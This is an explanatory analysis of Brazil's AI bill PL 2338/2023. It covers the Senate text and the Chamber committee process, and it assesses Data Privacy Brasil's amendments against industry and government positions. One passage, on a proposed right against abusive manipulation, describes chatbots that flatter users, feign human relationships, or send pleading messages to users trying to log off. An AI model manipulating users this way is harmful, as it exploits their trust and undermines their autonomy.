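# Data Privacy Brasil and the Chamber of Deputies debate on Brazil's AI bill

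## What did the Senate send to the Chamber, and how does the Chamber decide on it?

Bill PL 2338/2023 would be Brazil's first general law on artificial intelligence. It would prohibit some uses of AI, attach duties to others, grant rights to people affected by AI systems, and make the national data protection authority (ANPD) the head of a network of regulators. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, on 17 March 2025.

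Data Privacy Brasil is one of the civil-society organisations trying to influence the deputies. It was formed in 2023, when a school founded in 2018 to teach privacy and data protection in practical terms joined with a non-profit, non-partisan research association concerned with fundamental rights and imbalances of power. Bruno Bioni, Mariana Rielli and Rafael Zanatta direct it. According to its *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), it does public-interest research and "civic audits", and also offers courses, certification and consultancy. These services matter a little when reading its proposals, because a law with many compliance duties would also create demand for compliance training.

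Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the bill in May 2023. It went to a temporary committee, whose rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, rewrote it several times. Meanwhile, senators filed almost 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). Only four senators recorded their opposition in the final vote, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The same vote shelved seven other AI bills, including one by a deputy, Eduardo Bismarck.

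### What the Senate text contains

Gomes set out the full text in *Complementação de Voto* on 3 December 2024, and the Senate made only small changes over the next week. The bill would cover any machine-based system that infers from the data it receives how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Article 1 exempts private non-economic use, systems used only for national defence, research and testing before a product reaches the market, and services that only store or transmit data.

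Article 5 gives rights to anyone affected by an AI system, whatever the system's level of risk. People have a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, and standard icons must make this easy to see. They keep their privacy and data protection rights, in particular those under Brazil's general data protection law (LGPD). They also have a right not to suffer unlawful or abusive discrimination, which includes a right to have biased systems corrected.

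Further rights apply only where the system is high risk. Article 6 lets the affected person demand an explanation of a decision, recommendation or prediction, contest it, and obtain human review, "taking into account" the context, the risk and the state of the art. Pacheco's original bill gave the right to an explanation to everyone affected by an AI system, according to the English version in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023*, 2023).

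Article 13 prohibits the uses of AI that the bill classes as excessive risk. Nobody may develop or use AI to push people into behaviour that harms health, safety or other fundamental rights, or to exploit their vulnerabilities to the same end. The article also bans developing or using AI to assess how likely someone is to commit a crime based on their personality or past, or to help produce child sexual abuse material. Public bodies may not rank citizens with a universal score that illegitimately or disproportionately governs their access to services. Autonomous weapons are also banned, although the exemption for national defence in article 1 seems to allow many of them.

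Article 13 also prohibits live remote biometric identification in public spaces, which covers facial recognition by street cameras, but it makes four exceptions:

- criminal investigations, with a judge's prior authorisation and where no other means of proof is available;
- searches for victims or missing people, and serious, imminent threats to life or safety;
- people caught in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison;
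- the recapture of fugitives and the execution of arrest warrants and other court-ordered restrictions.

The exception for warrants is broad. Any use must be proportionate and strictly necessary, but as the text is written, police could scan a crowd for anyone with an outstanding warrant.

High-risk uses remain legal but carry extra duties. Article 14 lists twelve areas: critical infrastructure, student selection and assessment, hiring and management of workers, access to essential services, emergency calls, the courts, self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis, police analysis of large datasets, the weighing of evidence in investigations, emotion recognition, and border control. A system in one of these areas is not high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural task or does not influence the outcome. Regulators can add to the list after public participation and a regulatory impact analysis.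 Gomes defended the open list on competitive grounds, arguing that a closed one would give an unfair advantage to firms whose dangerous uses nobody had foreseen.

He made concessions on online platforms, however. On 3 December he removed the AI systems of internet applications from the high-risk list, calling the entry too generic. Two days later, according to the Senate's record, he accepted an amendment he had just rejected, which leaves rules on AI for content moderation and recommendation to a separate law.

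The main duty for high-risk systems is the algorithmic impact assessment (arts. 25 to 28), which documents how a system may affect people's fundamental rights and which measures reduce the harm. The developer or the deployer (the body that puts the system to use) must complete it before the system enters the market and update it periodically. The conclusions are public, except for trade secrets. The ANPD sets general criteria, while sector regulators settle the details and may relax the duty in some cases.

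The preliminary assessment, which comes earlier and establishes a system's level of risk, is voluntary for most systems. Gomes turned it from an obligation into a good practice that counts in a company's favour when a regulator sets a penalty. So a company with a high-risk system must assess its impact, but it breaks no rule by failing to check whether the system is high risk. The ANPD can reclassify a system and order an impact assessment only after it finds the system.

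Developers of general-purpose and generative AI must make the preliminary assessment (art. 29). If they find systemic risk, meaning potential for significant harm to fundamental rights, they must also document their tests and the remaining risks, and publish a summary of the training data.

For oversight, article 45 creates the national system for AI regulation and governance (SIA). The ANPD coordinates it and issues general rules. Sector authorities, such as the central bank for finance, write and enforce the specific rules for their own fields. Where an economic activity has no regulator of its own, the ANPD takes on full powers. In *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, commissioned by the association, Palma (2025) describes the ANPD as coordinator and "residual" regulator, whose general rules secure a minimum of uniformity. The SIA also has a council for cooperation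 among regulators and a committee of experts and scientists. Gomes refused to add seats for business confederations, arguing that the SIA coordinates public bodies and does not represent sectors of society. The design may still change, because the federal government has proposed a separate bill on the system. Marques Junior (2025) points out in *Indicação nº 121/2025* that this bill alters these provisions.

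The copyright articles (62 to 66) require developers to publish a summary of the protected works they have used. Research institutions, museums, archives, libraries and educational bodies may mine protected works without permission if they have lawful access, no commercial purpose and no tie to a for-profit AI supplier. Outside that exception, rights holders can forbid the use of their works, and anyone who uses them to develop AI has to pay. The amount depends partly on the size of the AI company and on how its products affect the market for the original works. Foreign rights holders who live abroad can claim payment only if their country gives Brazilians equivalent protection.

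Penalties under article 50 range from a warning to a permanent shutdown of the system. The text limits fines to R$50 million per infraction. For private companies, it also refers to a ceiling of 2 per cent of the group's gross revenue in Brazil in the previous year, excluding taxes. A company that supplies or uses a prohibited system faces at least a fine and a partial or total suspension of its activities.

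### A refused benefit, step by step

Suppose a woman applies for a social assistance benefit, and the agency uses an AI system that recommends refusing her application. This use is high risk because Article 14 lists systems that assess eligibility for public assistance. It would not be high risk if the software only sorted documents and had no influence on the result.

The duties begin before she applies. Either the supplier or the agency must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. The wording fits a commercial supplier better than an agency that builds its own tool, because it refers to placing a system on the market. But article 23 implies that public bodies have such assessments too, since it requires an agency to stop using a system if the assessment reveals risks that the agency can neither eliminate nor substantially reduce. The agency must also test for discriminatory results,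 document the degree of human oversight, and log who used the system, in which case and for what purpose.

After a refusal, the applicant is entitled to know that an AI system took part. She can ask for a free explanation in plain language, which must come within a "reasonable" time. (Pacheco's original bill gave fifteen days, extendable once.) She can also contest the decision and have a person review it. She has stronger protection than a private company's customer because article 23 requires public bodies to make explanation and human review easy and effective, and puts the competent official in charge of both.

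Article 8 has a weak point. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but accepts "effective alternative measures" where oversight is provably impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), the Rights on the Net Coalition (Coalizão Direitos na Rede), a group of more than 50 civil-society organisations, instead proposed barring from the market any system that does not allow human oversight. The coalition has the better argument on welfare benefits, because a welfare agency can always have officials decide the cases themselves.

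If the agency ignores her, she can complain to the competent administrative body or go to court, alone or as part of a collective action. In a claim for damages, the judge must shift the burden of proof to the other side if she is poorly placed to prove her case or if the way the system works makes proof excessively burdensome (art. 37). Article 50 exempts public bodies from fines but not from other sanctions, such as suspension of the system. It is unclear who would impose these on the agency, because the ANPD's residual powers cover economic activities without a regulator, and a welfare benefit does not seem to be one.

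The original bill, as AGORA reproduces it, named credit scoring as high risk, but the Senate text does not. A lender's system would be high risk only if credit counts as an "essential" private service or if regulators add it to the list. Otherwise, a borrower who is refused a loan has the basic rights in article 5 and those in the LGPD. The LGPD already allows people to request a review of fully automated decisions about their credit profile, but it does not guarantee that a human will do the review.

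### The committee and the way back to the Senate

In the Chamber, a special committee studies the bill and gives an opinion before the full house votes. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, created the committee on 4 April 2025. A second act, on 29 April, named its members and called them to a first meeting on 20 May. Under Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025), the committee has 33 full members, plus one seat that rotates among parties otherwise left out, and an equal number of substitutes. The 29 April list left four of the 34 full seats vacant. Of the 30 deputies named, six belonged to the right-wing Liberal Party and five to the federation led by President Lula's Workers' Party, so neither side could win a vote without the parties between them.

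Luísa Canziani, of the centrist PSD, chairs the committee. Its rapporteur is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, of the conservative PP. He is the person to persuade because he writes the report and proposes the text the members vote on. A special committee usually has the equivalent of 40 plenary sessions to finish, but the Chamber can extend that (Congresso em Foco, *Regulação da IA avança Câmara instala comissão dia 20*, 2025).

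The committee's timetable, Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), dates from 27 May and has four phases. Public hearings came first, with ten dates between 10 June and 9 September. They were to cover, in order, definitions and models of regulation, fundamental rights, the SIA, competitiveness, infrastructure, copyright and the use of AI in public services. The plan promised balanced panels and reserved places for civil society at every hearing except the last. Seminars in Brazil's five regions and an international seminar would follow from September to November. Ribeiro was to deliver his report by 25 November, and the committee would debate it and vote before the end of the year. The committee missed these dates. On 24 November, the day before the report was due, it was still holding a regional seminar in Fortaleza. *Informação Técnica*, by Carneiro and Fernandes, two of the Chamber's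 legislative consultants, summarised that seminar for the members.

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber for review under article 65 of the Constitution. If the deputies approve the Senate text unchanged, it goes to the president of the republic, who can sign or veto it. If they reject it, the bill fails. If they amend it, it returns to the Senate, where the senators can accept the amendments or restore their own wording, but cannot write a third version. Amendments would therefore delay the bill but give supporters of the Senate text a second chance to defend it.

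## What does Data Privacy Brasil want the Chamber to keep, and what does it want changed?

Days before the Senate vote, two of the association's directors asked both houses to pass the bill "without any setbacks or changes to the democratic achievements made thus far" (Zanatta and Rielli 2024, *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*). In September 2025 the association sent the Chamber's special committee proposals to amend 21 articles and add nine.

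Data Privacy Brasil wrote the proposals for the deputies' advisers. Each item gives the present wording, a justification and a proposed wording, with the changes in red. An adviser could copy most of the proposed wording straight into an amendment. The format also makes it easy to compare the wording with its justification, and in several places the wording doesn't achieve the stated aim.

### What it leaves alone

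The association would keep most of the bill's structure. It proposes no change to the definition of an AI system, the split between excessive and high risk, the rights to explanation and human review, the copyright articles or the fines. Its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) had already warned that industry was trying to delete the copyright chapter and exempt more stages of development from impact assessment. Zanatta and Rielli also thought it crucial that regulators could add new high-risk uses, and reported pressure, "possibly supported by the federal government", to weaken that power.

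More surprisingly, the association does not try to reverse three defeats it had complained about. In its 2024 note, it defended the rule on recommendation algorithms, which Gomes dropped from the high-risk list the same day. It also regretted that Gomes, at the request of the National Confederation of Industry, had removed provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments. Throughout 2024, the association had also opposed live facial recognition. The September 2025 proposals restore neither the algorithm rule nor the layoff provisions, and they leave all four exceptions for facial recognition unchanged. Workers might regain a say in impact assessments, but only through a general right of participation.

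### New rights and definitions

That right would go into article 6. People affected by a high-risk system could take part in the preliminary assessment and the algorithmic impact assessment, and the assessors would have to consider their objections. Civil organisations could exercise the right on their behalf. The woman refused a benefit in the earlier example could therefore have had a representative take part in an assessment before the agency bought the software. Data Privacy Brasil could be such a representative, so it is also asking for a role for organisations like itself.

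The assessment would have to identify risks to vulnerable groups and invite those groups to take part. The Senate text often uses "vulnerable group" but defines only vulnerability. The association proposes defining a vulnerable group as people who, because of characteristics such as cognitive, social, ethnic-racial, economic or age conditions, run a greater risk of disproportionate harm from AI. It gives children, older people and people with disabilities as examples. The definition doesn't list gender, but the words "such as" mean it could be included.

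Data Privacy Brasil wants Article 5, which applies at every level of risk, to include a right not to be abusively manipulated by AI in ways that harm personal autonomy. It has in mind chatbots that flatter their users or give the impression of a human relationship, and heavy use that may feed paranoia or a distorted sense of reality. It expects developers to respond by making their products less human-like. Article 13 already prohibits AI meant to induce harmful behaviour, so the new right would matter most where the harm is harder to show, for example when a companion app sends pleading messages to a user who tries to log off. But the proposal doesn't define when manipulation becomes "abusive".

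The association's proposals against disinformation are weaker than its justification for them. It says that the bill lacks compulsory labels for content altered by AI, and that the bill should hold those who produce and spread disinformation responsible. Yet the association proposes no new rule on liability, and its label would cover only commercial and advertising content, so a faked speech by a candidate would not need one. The Senate text already requires an identifier in synthetic content, as Zanatta and Rielli note, but that identifier may be readable only by software. The other two changes would add disinformation to the audits in voluntary governance programmes and make critical media literacy part of public digital education.

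The association also wants AI made solely for national defence to respect due process and the bill's principles and foundations, an idea it takes from the LGPD. The change is modest. The ban on autonomous weapons is among the prohibitions in article 13, not the principles, so a weapon exempt from the ban today would probably stay exempt.

### A user whose posts train a model

The proposal that would affect the most people is a right to object to the use of personal data for building databases and training AI. For example, a social network may update its terms of use and privacy policy, then by default train a model on photographs and comments its users have posted over many years. Data Privacy Brasil says X, LinkedIn and Meta have trained models on users' posts in this way.

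The company relies on "legitimate interest" instead of asking for his consent. This is one of the grounds on which the LGPD allows an organisation to process personal data. Article 18 of the LGPD lets him object to processing without consent only if the processing breaks the law, and the company can reply that its interest is legitimate and it has broken no law. To win, he has to show that the company wrongly weighed its interest against his rights, and he has probably never seen how it weighed them. He can complain to the ANPD, whose guide on legitimate interest treats the right to object as essential. The association says that neither the ANPD's action nor the existing mechanisms have been enough against several companies acting in the same way.

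Under the proposed article 5, he would not have to show that the company broke the law, and on the natural reading his objection would override the company's legitimate interest. This is a real improvement, but the company could still start processing data by default and wait for people to object. Article 5 says that people exercise its rights under the conditions set out in the chapter, but the association adds none for this right, such as a deadline for the company to comply, a duty to notify users or a standard form. If the company hides the objection form six menus deep, he will still have much the same practical problem despite the stronger right.

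It is also unclear what happens if he objects after the model is trained. The company would presumably have to leave his posts out of the next training run, but the wording does not require it to retrain the existing model, withdraw it or pay him. But under the copyright articles, as Zanatta and Rielli explain, a developer remains liable for damages when a rights holder forbids the use of a work after training. So the man may have a stronger claim as the author of his photographs than as the person who appears in them.

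His sister has no account, but she appears in many of the photographs. The proposed right isn't limited to users, so in principle she could object too. However, article 5 protects people "affected" by an AI system, and the company might argue that appearing in a training set does not affect her. She also wouldn't be notified of the new terms. To honour her objection, the company would have to find her in other people's posts, perhaps using facial recognition, which she would especially dislike. The proposal also doesn't specify whether her brother's objection covers photographs of him that his friends have posted, or copies another developer has already collected.

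The most serious problem is in article 1, which exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. Developers train new models at that stage, so a company could argue that the right does not yet apply. The exemption does require compliance with data protection law, but the man would still have to rely on article 18 of the LGPD, as he did before. The association could avoid this by proposing an amendment to the LGPD itself, or by stating that the new right applies during development.

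### Risk and impact assessment

The association proposes small changes to the list of prohibited uses. The ban on inducing harmful behaviour would refer to mental as well as physical health, and the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would also cover financial harm. In the high-risk list, the association wants to broaden the entry on courts to include administrative procedures and decisions. But it keeps the words that exclude systems assisting "administrative acts and activities", so the amended entry would both include and exclude much of the same software. A drafting note about judgments and appeals is still in the document under this proposal, which suggests the proposal is unfinished.

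The proposals on impact assessment are more important:

| | Senate text | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | Voluntary for most systems; sector regulators may simplify or waive it | Compulsory; the ANPD may simplify it |
| Method of the impact assessment | Minimum contents only: risks, benefits and mitigation | Four stages and a longer list of contents |
| Rules on procedure | ANPD sets general criteria; sector regulators also set criteria, timing and exceptions | ANPD goes first; sector regulators may then add specific rules |
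| Public participation | In cases that regulators choose | Compulsory, unless the ANPD simplifies or waives it |
| Publication | Conclusions, minus trade secrets | The whole assessment, minus trade secrets |

The compulsory preliminary assessment is the best of these. It closes the loophole for companies that never check their systems' level of risk. The association argues that it would even reduce costs, because companies would learn early whether they need the full study. That may be true for companies with high-risk systems, but it gives the others an extra, though light, duty.

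The four stages are preparation, identification of risks, mitigation and monitoring. A developer would have to record, among other things, the foreseeable risks and benefits, the likelihood of harm, the number of people it might affect, how the system works, the results of tests for discrimination, and the reasons for accepting any remaining risk. The association says the first version of the bill had no adequate method, but the jurists' draft behind Pacheco's bill did describe stages. That draft also made the preliminary assessment compulsory, so on both points the association is largely asking the Chamber to restore earlier provisions.

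The association also wants to take away the sector regulators' power to set the procedure. It argues that the current text can be read as letting each regulator write its own criteria and exceptions. Companies whose regulator acted slowly would face enforcement later than others, and a regulator that acted early might have to rewrite its rules once the ANPD published the general ones. The association proposes allowing sector regulators to issue specific rules only after the ANPD has issued its general regulation.

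This could cause the delay it is meant to prevent. If the ANPD took three years, the health regulator could not fill the gap. Writing a minimum method into the law reduces the danger, since companies could start without waiting for either regulator. But the drafting undermines that minimum. One new article sets out the full method, and the next says that impact assessments "will follow" a simplified procedure. Because the simplified procedure is not limited to small companies or any other group, a company would naturally choose it.

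Sector regulators would gain one new power over assessments, which is to decide when outside professionals must carry out or audit them. The association's consultancy business could benefit.

### The ANPD and the sector regulators

The same preference for a strong centre runs through the changes to the SIA, where the Senate text leaves most of the regulating to the sector agencies. The association would let the ANPD:

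- issue binding general rules on any subject, where the Senate text gives a closed list;
- set parameters that sector regulators must follow;
- review their high-risk classifications;
- take priority in opening enforcement proceedings, inviting sector regulators when it sees fit;
- give the final administrative interpretation of the law.

Before making rules, the ANPD would have to hold a public consultation and a hearing, and study the regulatory impact.

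If a bank uses AI to decide on loans, the Senate text would have the central bank decide whether such systems are high risk and supervise the bank. Under the proposal, the ANPD could review that decision and open a case against the bank itself. The association argues that two regulators with overlapping powers will produce contradictory rules, and that somebody has to be able to resolve conflicts between them. This is reasonable, but the proposal does not fully resolve them. Under Article 16, sector regulators' technical rules would still prevail in their own markets. And the ANPD's new power is to review a classification "as high risk", which could mean that it can remove a system from the central bank's list but not add one.

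The association also wants to bring Cade, Brazil's competition authority, into the SIA. The Senate text already requires SIA members to pass relevant information to Cade and allows Cade to demand access to training data, but it does not specify how the bodies should work together. The association proposes joint investigations and remote access to documentation and training data, limited to what an investigation needs. In regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under relaxed rules, regulators would have to consider the effects on competition and justify any relaxation.

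The SIA's committee of experts and scientists would become a balanced body of members from government, research, business and civil society. The ANPD would provide its secretariat and budget. The committee would advise, whereas the Senate text has it "guide and supervise". This change would bring business into the SIA, which Gomes had refused to do, but it would bring in civil society as well.

### Police, public bodies and data

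Some of the strongest proposals concern public security. A public national register would list every AI system the police use, along with its supplier, purpose, legal basis, any impact assessments or audits, and incident history. Public defenders and prosecutors would have regular access to the data and the automated decisions. Congress would receive an annual report with figures by race, gender, region and social class. If a system violated someone's rights, that person would be entitled to full compensation, and the police force's internal affairs office would have to investigate immediately and publish a report.

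An independent academic, civil organisation or expert would have to give an opinion on a system's risk of discrimination before the police used it. The proposal doesn't say what follows from a negative opinion, so the police could apparently use the system anyway. A separate, stronger provision would ban police AI from connecting to health, education, welfare or civil biometric databases unless a specific law allowed it. The facial-recognition exception for arrest warrants would remain, but police could not link the cameras to the civil identity database without such a law.

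The association also wants the public to have a right to environmental, urban and social information about data centres. The right would apply to private companies that receive public money or tax breaks, and data-centre companies could not withhold energy and water figures as trade secrets.

The provisions on data governance come from joint work with the IDP, a law school and research institute. Bruno Bioni and Laura Schertel Mendes, who both worked with the committee of jurists that drafted the original bill, helped write them. The provisions define data governance as the structures, rules, strategies and forms of dialogue that regulate how people use and manage data. They define interoperability as the ability of different systems and organisations to share and reuse data safely and lawfully. A "data ecosystem" is infrastructure for responsible sharing among public, private and civil bodies,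 and the "data life cycle" runs from the creation of data to its deletion.

The association's main document would require public bodies to promote interoperability when they develop or use AI, and would let sector regulators set up data ecosystems. The joint text by Data Privacy Brasil and the IDP goes much further. AI systems and other digital services sold in Brazil would need open interfaces. Cloud and AI providers would have to let customers move their data at no extra cost, and companies would have to share readily available non-personal data with users and third parties on fair terms. Both documents say that data governance deserves its own laws, which is a good argument for keeping these obligations out of the AI bill, as the main document mostly does.

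### Does this preserve the Senate text?

It is fairer to read Zanatta and Rielli's appeal as opposing changes that undo what the Senate achieved than as opposing all changes. On this reading, the Senate text is a minimum, and the association can consistently defend it while proposing to strengthen it. The new rights, the compulsory preliminary assessment and the police register fit this reading. If Zanatta and Rielli wanted no changes at all, the association has abandoned that position.

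It does not fit the ANPD's new powers. Zanatta and Rielli themselves write that in 2024 the Senate dropped the idea of a central authority, which had been a major concern for business, and built the SIA around the existing regulators. When Gomes presented his report, he could cite the support of the banks' federation and São Paulo's industry federation as well as the Rights on the Net Coalition. Letting the ANPD overrule the central bank changes the arrangement those groups supported, even if it improves it.

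The case against reopening the text is mostly tactical. Any amendment sends the bill back to the Senate, and an organisation that proposes changes to 21 articles is in a weak position to object when industry proposes its own. The Senate text also had support in the federal government. In *PL 2338/2023 Proteção de direitos fundamentais e novas tecnologias de Inteligência Artificial*, Pita, speaking for the presidency's communications secretariat, praised it as much improved, more flexible and designed for Brazilian conditions. The association could have defended that text and left everyone else to argue for changes.

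But defending just the present text would have worked only if the deputies were likely to pass the bill unchanged, and a committee that plans its own hearings and report probably won't. Once amendments are coming anyway, an organisation that makes no further requests has nothing to concede in negotiation. Asking for changes is also less risky because the Senate has the final say on amendments. On balance the association was right to ask for more, but it would have been wiser to ask for fewer changes and leave alone the division of power among regulators, where it had most to lose if others reopened the deal too.

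## What do industry and the federal government want, and how does the association answer?

The special committee heard its first outside speakers on 10 June 2025, and Bruno Bioni spoke for the association. According to Abinee's *Agenda do Congresso Nacional* (2025), a weekly bulletin from the electronics industry, the committee also invited:

- Dario Durigan, executive secretary of the Finance Ministry;
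- Affonso Nina of Brasscom, which represents information-technology and communications companies;
- Andriei Gutierrez, for the software companies' association ABES and São Paulo's commerce federation;
- Cleber Zanchettin of the Brazilian Computer Society;
- Laura Schertel Mendes, from the committee of jurists behind the original bill.

The deputies asked them what legislative strategy Brazil should follow, what regulation it needs now, which systems to regulate and how, what problems the law should address, and which foreign or domestic models might suit the country.

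In its slides for the hearing, *Conceitos de IA e Modelos de Regulação* (2025), Brasscom asked for a "dynamic and light" law rather than the bill's rejection. It wanted the deputies to look beyond Europe to Japan, India and South Korea, and to leave copyright, consumer protection and crime to existing laws. It also wanted sector agencies to apply the law, and the state to pay for training, research and infrastructure.

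Durigan supported the bill on economic grounds. Data Privacy Brasil's *Regulation Won’t Hold Back AI Innovation in Brazil* quotes him as saying that regulation "brings predictability and attracts investment to the country". A few weeks later he told a seminar that risk management and adaptability should guide the rules, according to MLex's *Brazilian economic official advocates for flexible AI regulation* (2025). Predictability and adaptability conflict to some extent, because a company can plan around a rule only if the rule doesn't change.

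Companies also reached legislators outside the hearings. Members of Congress and representatives of the São Paulo, Minas Gerais and Goiás state governments met Silicon Valley companies between 22 and 25 September 2025 to discuss AI and the bill, according to a cable from Brazil's consulate in San Francisco to the foreign ministry (Itamaraty, 2025). The cable shows that the companies had access to legislators, but not that they influenced them. Legislators have good reasons to talk to companies they may regulate, but it is harder for opponents to answer on the record after such meetings than at a public hearing.

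### Costs and innovation

At the June hearing, the association disputed the claim that regulation kills innovation. It argued that the Consumer Protection Code and the LGPD are broad laws that have not harmed the market economy, and that healthcare, civil aviation and finance innovate a great deal under heavy regulation. It also cited Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, as a product of co-regulation by the central bank and financial institutions.

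This is enough to refute the claim that any rule would be fatal, but it does little to answer Brasscom, which did not make that claim and asked for lighter rules. A market can survive a law that keeps some companies out, and nobody counts the companies that never started. Pix is also a poor comparison, because the central bank built it and made the large banks join. It shows that a public body can innovate, but it is little evidence of what happens when the law makes a company document the risks of its own product.

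Data Privacy Brasil also asked ChatGPT to play a lobbyist against "any and all legislation" on AI and give deputies three quick, simple arguments. ChatGPT's arguments were shallow, and the association found them close to what it often hears from people who want weak rules. But the prompt had asked for shallow arguments, and asking for the best case against the algorithmic impact assessment would have been more useful.

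That case is about fixed costs. For example, a company with eight employees that sells software for ranking job applicants would need an impact assessment, because hiring is a high-risk use. The assessment takes roughly the same work whether the company has twenty customers or twenty thousand, so a large competitor can spread the cost over many more sales. The association's proposals would increase the work by adding a compulsory preliminary assessment, four stages and public participation.

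The association's argument that an early check saves money doesn't help this company, which already knows that hiring software is high risk. The simplified procedure could help a lot, but companies of any size could probably use it, so it would answer the objection about cost by giving up much of the assessment.

FIEMG, the industry federation of Minas Gerais, and the association both accept limiting the right to human review to high-risk systems. In *Privacidade em Pauta*, a guide to the bill for companies, FIEMG justifies the limit by saying that offering review of every automated decision could be costly and complex, but it gives no figure. The cost depends mainly on how many people request a review. If an employer's software rejects 9,900 applicants and each review takes ten minutes, the employer needs about 83 hours if 5 per cent of them request one. If everyone does, it needs 1,650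 hours, which is most of a working year for one person.

FIEMG also says that the lack of a specific law creates legal uncertainty for companies. Durigan and the association make a similar argument, and FIEMG's claim is consistent with the support that the banks' federation and São Paulo's industry federation gave the Senate text. Industry is divided over how strict the law should be, but much of it seems to prefer some law to none.

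While the bill was still in the Senate, the digital-economy chamber camara-e.net accepted in its *Nota da Câmara Brasileira da Economia Digital* (2024) that the text had improved, but asked for rules that attract investment and preserve Brazilians' full access to new technologies. Presumably it feared that companies would launch products late in Brazil, or not at all. The association's examples don't address this concern, because a foreign developer can hold back a product for a year, while a Brazilian bank can't leave the country over a new rule. Brazil is a large market, though, so the threat is probably more credible for experimental features than for whole products.

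### Which systems should the law cover?

Brasscom argued that the deputies should define risk before classifying "hypothetical" uses, and should consider how likely the harm is. According to FIEMG, the Senate text already partly does this, because article 14 takes account of the probability and severity of harm. But the evidence is hard to get, since a regulator can't estimate how often hiring software wrongly rejects people unless companies test it and keep the results.

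The association's compulsory preliminary assessment would help produce that evidence, so the association has a good answer to Brasscom on this point. The extra burden also seems modest, because FIEMG already tells companies that they classify their own systems through a "documented self-assessment", meaning the preliminary assessment. A company that follows this advice would already be doing most of what the compulsory assessment would require.

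The association is less convincing on changes to the list of high-risk uses. A company might launch a product in an unregulated category and find two years later that a regulator has reclassified it. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) published a similar warning in May 2026 that the law may undermine the predictability it is supposed to provide if the deputies keep the bill as it is. The association can reply that the required consultation and impact study would give companies notice, but a company with a product already on sale also needs time to comply. A fixed transition period would provide that time while still allowing additions to the list.

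Brasscom warns that "not everything is AI." Automated systems are much older than current AI, and a law on AI could cover ordinary software. But a rejected job applicant suffers the same harm whether the software learned its rules from data or a programmer wrote them. This could support either a broad definition of AI or Brasscom's view that general laws should deal with the harm.

The association's favourable examples, the Consumer Protection Code and the LGPD, are general laws that already apply to AI. To justify another law, the association has to show where these fall short. It can point to human review and objections to AI training, where the LGPD is weak. These gaps are a better argument for the bill than the claim that earlier laws did no damage.

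Brasscom also warned that the European Union was revising its AI law because the law had obstructed technological development. The European Commission did propose in November 2025 to postpone the law's duties for high-risk AI. The proposed delay is a reason to prepare guidance and technical standards before the duties take effect, but it is weak evidence that the duties are wrong. South Korea, one of Brasscom's alternatives, also has a law that imposes duties on "high-impact" AI.

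Some speakers wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. In *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial*, the association's study of the hearings, Rodrigues, Nóvoa and Mendonça (2025) record an analogy between an engine and a car, presumably meaning that the law should regulate the car and not the engine, because the engine's maker cannot foresee every vehicle that will contain it. Rodrigues et al. do not name the speakers, and they say that the study does not express the association's position.

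The job-ranking company probably buys access to a foreign developer's model and can't inspect how the developer trained it. If the law regulates only uses, the company's eight employees carry the duties and the developer carries none, which conflicts with the aim of keeping barriers to entry low. The right against abusive manipulation that Data Privacy Brasil proposes also depends on regulating developers, because they shape much of a chatbot's behaviour during training.

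### Paying for training data

The bill's copyright provisions would make developers pay for works as well as document their use. At the hearing of 10 September 2025, Antônio Paulo da Silva Santos of the National Federation of Journalists asked the deputies to keep and strengthen these provisions. According to the transcript from Câmara dos Deputados (2025), he wanted compulsory payment whenever developers train AI on journalists' work. He said that Brazilian journalism had lost 10,982 formal jobs between 2013 and 2023, about 18 per cent of the total. Most of that decade came before ChatGPT, so the losses show that the profession is fragile but don't measure AI's effect on it.

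Rodrigues and colleagues found two alternatives in the hearings. One is an opt-out through robots.txt, a file in which a website owner tells automated programs which pages not to collect. The other is to charge for commercial use of the AI system instead of for training.

The opt-out would reverse the Senate's rule, under which most developers have to pay even if the rights holder hasn't forbidden the use. Developers could use a site's content for free unless its robots.txt file forbade it. A newspaper could protect its own site this way, but a photographer couldn't edit the file on every site that had copied her pictures. The file also wouldn't remove anything from a collection that a developer already had.

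Charging for commercial use is a more serious proposal. A small developer would pay nothing until it had a product to sell, and a foreign company would find it harder to avoid payment by training its model abroad. But someone would still have to work out how much each work contributed to the product.

The association would keep the copyright chapter as it is. This protects authors but does not solve the developer's problem of finding and paying the owners of millions of works. It also fits awkwardly with the association's proposal on personal data, which relies on people objecting, because it is hard to see why an opt-out should be enough to protect the personal data in a photograph if it is too weak to protect the copyright.

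### Safe harbours and deepfakes

The hearings also produced a proposal for a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from liability if it follows certain practices. A small company might find this more useful than a lighter assessment, because it would know when it had done enough. But it could also follow the listed practices and stop looking for harms that the list doesn't cover.

The presidency's communication secretariat wants to move liability in the other direction, at least for deepfakes. João Brant, its secretary for digital policy, told the September hearing that the bill's provisions were insufficient. He offered preliminary suggestions from a group of twenty legal experts that the presidency had set up:

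- protect people's images against deepfakes in the article on rights;
- strengthen the ban on deepfakes of child sexual abuse and prohibit intimate images made without consent;
- add information about the person shown, and their consent, to the identifier in synthetic content;
- protect satire, parody and criticism;
- make providers of generative AI bear some responsibility for criminal deepfakes that use public figures or brands.

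Brant's case for liability is that a social network may not know that a video is fake, whereas a generative AI system receives the request to make it. He limited the idea to public figures and brands because a provider can detect them during creation. The distinction is reasonable but doesn't settle every case, since a request for a video of a famous doctor recommending a pill could come from a fraudster or from the doctor's own advertising agency. Brant accepted that the deputies needed to approach liability with caution.

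He also said surveys showed that about half of Brazilians had been victims of digital fraud or had a close relative who had. The figure covers digital scams in general, so it does not measure the harm from deepfakes.

Brant and the association disagree about whether the bill should cover disinformation. Brant asked the deputies to follow the Senate and leave it out, partly to avoid political polarisation.

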